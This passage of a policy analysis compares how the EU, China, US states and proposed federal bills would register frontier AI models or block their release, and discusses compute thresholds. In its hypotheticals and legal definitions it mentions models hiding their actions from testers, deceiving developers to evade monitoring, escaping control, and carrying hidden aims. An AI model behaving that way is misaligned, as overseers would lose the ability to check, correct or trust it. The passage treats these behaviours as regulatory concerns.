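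On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU.

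Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

If proceedings open in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission would then have to set out preliminary findings and give each company at least 21 days to respond before it could fine it. That pace may be fair for punishing past conduct, but it would be far too slow for deciding whether a new model should go on sale, which is why the interim power matters. Nothing in the Commission's statement suggests that it has used that power.

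### New York, California and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to compulsory registration than any other US state law. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The developer must also pay its share of the cost of running the scheme. Because the rule covers more than release, a developer that trains a model in New York or uses one only internally also needs a statement.

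The statement, however, lists only the developer's names, offices, major owners and three contacts, with no information about its models. A developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the details change materially, and could otherwise release any number of models without filing again. The state publishes a list of developers that have filed. Failing to file or to correct false information can cost a developer $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, a small sum for companies of this size.

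Registration in New York is complete on filing. A new office in the New York Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers, will run it. The office can require further information in the statement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking authority as broad. The office could conceivably use that authority to ask about individual models. It would probably need a new law to refuse a statement because a model seemed dangerous, since the section of the law sets no safety standard.

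The rest of the RAISE Act requires developers to publish information about their models, as California does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the Act with California's SB 53, in force since January. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, regard the remaining differences as minor but meaningful.

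New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's definition of such an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The developer would have to report such deception to the state, but the state would have no specific power to suspend the model in response.

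These laws could indirectly prevent a model's release. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, according to Davis Polk's summary of the RAISE Act. If a company promises not to release a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, for example, then releasing one breaks the law. But the company writes its own framework and can revise it. In California, it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company that makes strict promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones, which may encourage developers to promise less.

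Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. It also centres on published frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus forming around that approach, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. From 2028, the Illinois law will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

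An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its own framework, and neither New York nor California provides for such a check in advance. But because the audit is annual and isn't tied to releases, many models will already be on the market when the auditor examines how the developer handled them. For the audit to delay a release, a legislature would have to require a new audit for each major model and make the release depend on the result.

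### One poorly understood model under each regime

A model might be very good at breaking into computer systems and sometimes work around restrictions for reasons its developer can't explain. In China, such a model might well pass filing if its answers were polite and politically acceptable, because the outcome would depend largely on the test questions. In the EU, the developer would have to set out the test results and argue that the risk was acceptable. The Commission could demand access and, if it found an apparent violation and acted in time, keep the model off the market. In the three US states, the developer could lawfully release the model if it met its filing and publication duties and followed its own framework.

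| Regime | Trigger | Waiting period | Evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, algorithm filing | Offering an algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilise people | None; the filing is due within 10 days after publication | Basic details and a self-assessment | None before launch |
| China, generative AI filing | Offering the public a generative AI service of that kind | Until the CAC completes the filing; two months on average in Beijing | Security assessment of training data and answers | Yes, by not completing the filing |
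| European Union | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | None | Notification; for signatories of the Code, also a safety framework and a Model Report | No approval needed, but the Commission can block a release in urgent cases and seek restriction or recall later |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | None once the developer has filed and paid | Company details, published framework and transparency report | None on safety grounds |
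| California, SB 53 | A large developer releases a frontier model | None | Published framework and transparency report | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Being a large frontier developer | None | Published framework; annual independent audit from 2028 | None |

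## Bills in the US Congress that would let the government stop a release

No federal statute specifically empowers an agency to block the release of a dangerous AI model. Five proposals written since late 2024 would change that to different degrees. A 2024 bill would let an official ban a model if its developer hasn't done enough to address certain risks, while a 2025 bill would bar release only by developers that fail to cooperate with federal testing. Two proposals from 2026 would require the government to establish an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a release, with a cabinet secretary deciding under one and a judge under the other. Another 2026 bill would give a federal board early access to the model.

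### The 2024 bill: a review that can end in a ban

In December 2024, the Republican senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, headed by an Under Secretary. According to an announcement from the office of Senator Angus King, one of the sponsors (*King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*), the bill aims to protect national security against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

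The office would design a standard evaluation for those five risks. The office would first estimate how well a person could create such a threat without a frontier model, and the evaluation would test for any increase over that baseline. The developer would run the evaluation itself and send the results to the Under Secretary with written notice that it wants to deploy the model.

The Under Secretary may then open a review, which must finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. Officials score the results against a standard rubric, ask for more material if they need it, and decide whether the developer has sufficiently reduced the risks. If it hasn't, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment and must explain the decision. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and each can take a further 90 days.

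The developer produces the evidence, but the official has to conclude from it that the safeguards fall short. The official doesn't have to show that harm is close or how many people it would hurt. This is a much easier standard to meet than those in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, both described below.

If the Under Secretary never opens a review, the developer may release the model. It may also be able to release the model during a review. The bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review", but it only forbids deploying a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, and it doesn't require the developer to wait until the 90 days are over. Read literally, the bill would let a developer send its notice on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The Secretary of Commerce can set timelines by regulation, which would probably close the gap. Writing the waiting period into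 the statute would be safer, because a ban in the tenth week would do little if the developer had already published the model's parameters.

The bill doesn't list poor understanding of a model as a ground for a ban. It also bars the office from requiring tests for anything beyond the five risks, so a model that deceives its own developer would matter to the office only if the deception was relevant to one of those risks. But a reviewer could argue that good test results from a model nobody understands don't prove that the developer has reduced the risk enough, and the standard is loose enough to allow that conclusion.

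### The 2025 bill: cooperation without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needs, which could include a model's code, parameters and training data. The bill would bar a developer that doesn't comply from deploying its model.

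Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" in ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Its transparency measures are substantial. The department would run classified tests, bring in outside assessors where feasible and attack the model as a skilled adversary might. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

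The government can stop a release by showing that the developer withheld something or stayed out of the programme, but not by showing that the model is dangerous. A developer that takes part and hands over everything may lawfully release its model whatever the report concludes, even if the model failed every test.

The bill is less clear about what happens if the department is slow. It sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define when a developer has finished participating. A developer that has joined the programme and answered every request is presumably in compliance, so it could release its model if the department did not respond. But a developer can't deploy a model while a request is unanswered, and a department that wanted more time could keep requesting material that the programme needed.

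A developer that can't explain its model is in no worse position than one that can, because it has to supply detailed information about the system but can't be expected to supply an explanation that doesn't exist.

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results and including recommendations on certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. McKernon and colleagues favour a similar order, in which the government gathers evidence before it considers licensing, but under the bill the government would also do the testing.

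### The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, contains both a register and a power to stop a model, but the two are almost unrelated.

The register works much like New York's. A large developer must keep a disclosure statement on file, but the statement contains nothing about any model, and the bill doesn't let any official reject it on safety grounds.

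The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

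The Secretary can issue a provisional order on only a preliminary determination, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too imminent.

If the Secretary serves such an order on 1 June, the developer has until 11 June to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 11 July, and the provisional order lapses on 16 July at the latest. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings of fact. A final order issued on 15 July would run until 13 October. The Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal.

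At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, which is a fairly light burden. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, also decides whether the evidence is adequate. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the final order is issued. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a judge looked at the reasons. The court would then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

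Other provisions make the power harder to abuse. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where needed. Every order must set out the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary also can't repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

If the Secretary does nothing, the developer may release the model. The bill doesn't require anyone to examine a new model before release. The largest developers must hire a licensed independent evaluator, which reports at least every six months. An evaluator that finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Commerce Department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a major change to a model. But a developer could release a new model between reports, before the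 evaluator had reached any conclusion about it.

If an evaluator finds weaknesses that fall short of an imminent danger, it recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to accept the recommendations, although the department's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a Secretary could argue that a present risk is enough, even if the harm might come much later. A court might well reject that argument on the grounds that emergency orders are meant for emergencies. Under either reading, the Secretary would need evidence of a foreseeable path to mass harm, and a developer's failure to understand its model isn't evidence of one. That understanding could matter more once an order was in force, because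 the Secretary could require an explanation of the dangerous behaviour before lifting the order. The Secretary would still have to lift it if the imminent risk ended for some other reason.

The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. States couldn't impose new duties on developers over disclosure, outside verification or incident reports concerning such risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Representative Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the sponsors mean to displace. The text on outside verification expressly mentions registration or approval as a condition of release, so a state probably couldn't adopt the stronger version of registration on its own.

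### The Warner bill: 45 days of access

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government might learn of a danger only after a model's release. Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill would address this weakness by giving a federal board access to a model 45 days before release. A July text of the bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) calls this body the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health.

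Access to the model doesn't by itself let the board refuse a release. It works as a 45-day waiting period, during which the developer has to let the board examine the model but doesn't have to persuade the board of anything.

Forty-five days is half the review period in the 2024 bill. It may be enough to run standard tests and repeat some of the developer's own, but it is little time to investigate a behaviour the developer has already failed to explain, especially if the board can't extend the period.

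Early access would be more useful if Congress combined it with a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The board could examine each model before release and refer any dangerous one to the Secretary, who could stop the release the same day. The Secretary would still have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The Anthropic draft: a court decides first

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

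These numbers are nearly the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department couldn't stop a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

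Independent evaluators would have to warn the department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim notes that they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. If he is right, the department would often have to rely on weak evidence to make its case.

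If the department doesn't file a petition, or the judge isn't persuaded, the release goes ahead. The government has the whole burden of proof, which would be harder to meet if the developer understood its model poorly.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the department would have to prove a serious danger to the public before the judge weighed those harms. The developer's lawyers could still cite the instruction when opposing an order.

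Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. He credits the draft with good provisions on company security and says it handles containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act.

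Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the reply. Cimino wrote that the company wants courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, but he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again. He also promised to revise the wording that overrides state law, which he had called "not precise enough".

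Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety. He argues that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also notes that under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice. If Anthropic's revised text gave judges the same power over AI models, that would address much of the complaint about speed, though the department would still get no deference when the court heard the full case.

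Anthropic's worry about abuse has some basis, and Mowshowitz says he takes it seriously. Hashim, a critic of the draft, describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch". An official who can switch off a company's main product can win major concessions just by threatening to do it. The FRONTIER Act would let that official act for weeks without review by a judge. Anthropic's draft removes this danger but would leave a possibly catastrophic model in use while the lawyers prepare.

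A compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the suspension within days. The government could then act before harm occurs, and the developer would get an independent decision much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

| Text | What stops a release | Who has to act, and before whom | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill | Insufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk | The Under Secretary reviews the developer's results and decides | The developer may release |
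| 2025 Senate bill | The developer's failure to take part or hand over material | The developer must satisfy the Department of Energy's requests | A developer that has complied may release |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order and defends it at a hearing, then in court | The developer may release |
| Warner bill | The 45-day access period delays release | The developer gives a federal board access | The access period runs out |
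| Anthropic draft | An imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damages | The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge | The developer may release |

### A worrying behaviour that nobody can explain

Suppose a developer finds that its new model sometimes hides from testers what it has done on a task. The developer has tried and failed to find out why. The model's scores on biological and cyber tests are unremarkable, and nobody can describe how the behaviour would soon hurt anyone. The developer reports all this honestly and wants to release the model next month.

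Under the 2024 bill, the model would probably go on sale, because hiding things from testers isn't one of the five risks. The Under Secretary's best argument would be that a model that conceals its actions may also have concealed what it can do in biology, so its reassuring scores prove little. That argument might support a ban, but the developer could answer it with better tests. No other text gives the government such a direct way to refuse a release because of what it doesn't know.

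The 2025 bill would have federal testers check the model for this kind of deception. They would describe it in their report, but the developer could still release the model.

If the FRONTIER Act were in force, the developer's evaluator could list the behaviour as a weakness and recommend that the developer delay the release until it knew more, but the developer could decline. The Secretary could order another assessment, but could stop the release only with evidence that the concealment created a foreseeable risk of mass harm. A hidden action in a test would probably not be enough on its own.

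Senator Warner's board would have access to the model for 45 days. It might find an explanation for the behaviour, or a danger that the developer had missed. If it found neither, the behaviour would still be unexplained when the access ended.

The answer is clearest under Anthropic's draft. The evaluator would have no imminent danger to report, and the Commerce Department would have no grounds to sue. If it sued anyway, the judge would not have to defer to the department and would have strong grounds to dismiss the case.

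To hold this model back, Congress would need to make missing information a ground for restriction, as US chemicals law does. Neither of the two Senate bills from 2024 and 2025 does this. The FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft both rule it out by requiring proof of imminent danger. Adding this ground to the 2024 bill would take the least redrafting, because that bill already requires the developer to submit evidence and an official to review it.

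### Where the texts stand

None of the five has become law. The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The 2025 bill, the FRONTIER Act and the Warner bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. If they lapse, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Anthropic's draft was only a discussion text.

Senate leaders have been negotiating a bill of their own. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge the decision by suing in federal court, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to start the lawsuit. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

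The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety involved the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said his subject was catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which would leave out most cases of unexplained behaviour. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

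Until Congress passes a law, testing before release depends largely on developers' consent. The executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary sharing of models, and the accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Developers that comply may show the government a great deal, but neither arrangement gives officials the power to refuse a release.

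## Deciding which models must register

A registration law needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its developer that makes registration compulsory. Most laws and bills use training compute, which a developer can work out before training starts. But compute is becoming a worse guide to which models are most capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, California's threshold.

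A legislature could instead base the registration requirement on a model's parameter count, its measured capabilities, or the developer's revenue or research spending. It could also let an official designate models one at a time, or combine these methods.

### Counting the operations

The compute used in a model's initial training is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns to predict. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

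A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

A training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of 10^26. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula for training compute includes only those parameters. A trillion-parameter model that uses 200 billion per token therefore needs the same 2.4 × 10^25 operations as a 200-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data.

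Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the example model writes 50 trillion tokens at this stage and learns from a tenth of them, the writing takes 2 × 10^25 operations and the learning takes 0.6 × 10^25. The model's total rises to 3 × 10^25 if the law counts only the learning, and to 5 × 10^25 if it counts both.

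This model would need another 7.6 × 10^25 operations after its initial training to reach 10^26, but a model that starts closer to the threshold would need far fewer. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported that industry observers put later training at 10 to 20% of a model's total compute, and that many expected the share to grow. If the initial training took 9 × 10^25 operations, later training would bring the total to exactly 10^26 at a 10% share and about 1.1 × 10^26 at a 20% share.

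Ball and Ramakrishnan list other complications that a law would have to address: training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, developers try techniques that turn out not to work, and they train models on text that other models wrote. If the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model had to repeat 1.2 × 10^25 operations after a crash, the model would exceed the threshold only if the repeated work counted. If two states had different rules on this, the developer would have to register the model in only one of them.

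A regulator could settle most of these points in a few pages of rules, as tax authorities do with harder ones. Models that keep learning after release are a more difficult case. If all the computing customers use counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually cross the registration threshold, however weak it was.

### What the 10^26 line misses

Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on X that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" allows for the possibility that the company's largest models, such as Claude Fable, used more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is well over the threshold. Its estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations is the highest in a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, according to Our World in Data.

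In 2026 the leading models fall on both sides of 10^26. The National Law Review explains that under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model above that line, but it must publish a transparency report only for a model that is itself above the line. A frontier developer could therefore release a highly capable model at 8 × 10^25 without publishing a report on it. If a state copied this definition into a law that let officials refuse a release, the officials could not block that model.

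Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is above the threshold. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of one group of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks several of them used less than a third of that. A regulator therefore needs the power to demand the actual figures.

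### Efficiency gains pull the line down while growth pushes it up

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many different tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls quickly:

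| Time passed | Share of the original compute | Compute for a capability that first took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^26 |
| One year | 1/6 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1/36 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 1/216 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After about 15 months, a developer could reproduce the capability with less compute than the EU's threshold. By the end of the third year, less than a twentieth of the threshold would be enough.

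The figure of 1/216 may exaggerate how much a small developer gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. But even if the true gain were only threefold a year, the required compute would fall to 1/27 in three years, and a fixed threshold would still go out of date.

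Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or roughly 80-fold every three years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

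These two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. Over three years, a legislature that started at 10^26 would have to lower its threshold to 4.6 × 10^23 to keep covering the same capability, or raise it to about 8 × 10^27 to keep covering only the largest models. It has to decide what the threshold is for before it can choose between these changes.

### Where risk begins and where government stops seeing

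Hadfield sets the threshold at the point where government can no longer see what developers are doing, rather than the point where models become dangerous. In 2023, that was just above GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues also recommend a threshold just above the current generation of models, so that the register covers every next-generation model while developers have little paperwork for models already on the market.

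A threshold set for this purpose should rise as the largest training runs grow, because officials who already know a generation of models well gain little from more filings about similar ones. It could be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. At the end of 2026 that would be about 9.4 × 10^25 operations, which would leave out many Claude models that Anthropic trained with much less. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and also of secrecy, since a company can hide an efficient method as easily as a large data centre.

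If registration is meant to prevent harm, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when it costs less to train, and if anything more worrying, because more people can afford to make one.

The same law can sensibly use both kinds of line. Suppose a university publishes everything about a small model that designs proteins, including its data. By Hadfield's reasoning, officials have no cause to register the model because they can already see all of it, but it might still be dangerous. A huge secret model, on the other hand, might turn out to be harmless. The government has good reason to require a filing for it, but should not refuse its release just because it is above the line for registration.

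If registration includes a power to refuse release, borrowing the threshold from a disclosure scheme can be a mistake, because that threshold wasn't designed to identify dangerous models. A legislature would do better to set one threshold for filing and a separate test for which models can be refused release.

### Compute as a first filter, and Hooker's criticism

Despite these faults, compute has a practical advantage. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the state's legislature wants from a definition: developers should be able to tell before training or release whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. Compute does well on the first criterion because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance, and it is reasonably simple. Outside checking is harder, though a cloud company that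 rents out the chips has some idea of how much computing a customer used.

Scaling laws describe the observed tendency of models trained with more compute to perform better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using compute to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests and risk assessments then help determine which safety measures are appropriate, and regulators add other measures as the technology changes. If compute is only a first filter, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to complete some tests and paperwork. The consequences would be much more serious if crossing the threshold were enough to block a release.

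In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the link between training compute and risk, because many techniques make a model much better without adding to its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), quote her as saying that current thresholds leave these techniques out entirely. They also cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a fixed threshold encourages developers to stay just below it without making their models any less dangerous.

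Events soon supported Hooker's argument. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Both models also do better when given more time to think, and measures of training compute don't include the computing this uses.

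Hooker's criticism seriously weakens the case for a law that treats every model below the line as safe. It also weakens Heim and Koessler's proposal, though less, because they use the line only as a first filter. Such a filter is expected to catch some harmless models, which later tests can clear. But nobody examines the dangerous models it misses, so later tests can't correct that mistake.

McKernon and colleagues try to reduce the number of such misses by adding other measures of size. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

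- at least 10^26 operations of training
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 operations, if the model learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes such work easier

Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations, so the parameter rule covers the model but the compute rule doesn't. But parameter count alone is a weak trigger, as o1-mini showed. The last of the four conditions is the most useful because it ties a much lower threshold to a particular danger.

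The same paper would require a complete new filing when a later version exceeds the best registered model in its family by about 20% in size, compute or data. This margin is looser than it sounds. If better methods make compute six times as effective each year, they match a 20% increase in compute in about five weeks. The paper partly allows for this by requiring a new family entry after two years. It would also require a new filing for a 20% rise in dangerous capabilities, once reliable tests exist.

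### Measuring capability directly

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he questioned whether the law should regulate AI systems based on their cost and computation or on their actual risks. Basing the law on actual risks sounds better, but it is hard to write into a statute.

One option is a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covers as in the two before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the law set the threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was covered. A general score also doesn't distinguish a model that is good at mathematics from one that is good at making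 pathogens.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model that has finished its initial training predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This is close to the stronger version of registration, except that the companies would impose the limits on themselves.

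Kaplan welcomes the idea and published Anthropic's figures in response, but he sees drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities at release. A regulator would also need to choose the test text and keep it secret, or developers could train on it.

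Ball and Ramakrishnan object to any trigger that refers to dangerous capabilities. If finding such a capability brings a developer under the law, the developer can stay outside it by not looking, yet the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. They also argue that nobody yet agrees on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them, and that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training.

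This objection is convincing if capability is the only criterion for registration. It is much weaker if something else, such as the size of the company, already obliges the developer to run the tests. The developer then can't avoid registration by remaining unaware of what its models can do, and the test results can decide which of them need a full review.

### Regulating companies instead of models

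Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI developers, whatever models they build. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and US regulators supervise many institutions according to features such as their size. Drug regulation applies to individual products, because a later problem at the factory doesn't usually make medicine that has already shipped more dangerous. An AI company's later mistakes can spread much further. For example, if it uses a model with hidden bad aims to help build the next one, the new model may inherit the fault even if it looks safe on its own.

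Some risks don't come from any single model. A company may fail to guard a valuable training method from spies, or miss a saboteur on its staff. It may also run hundreds of small models together, each far below a compute threshold, on a task that one large model would otherwise do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can understand a spending threshold without knowing how models work, and small startups clearly fall below this one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

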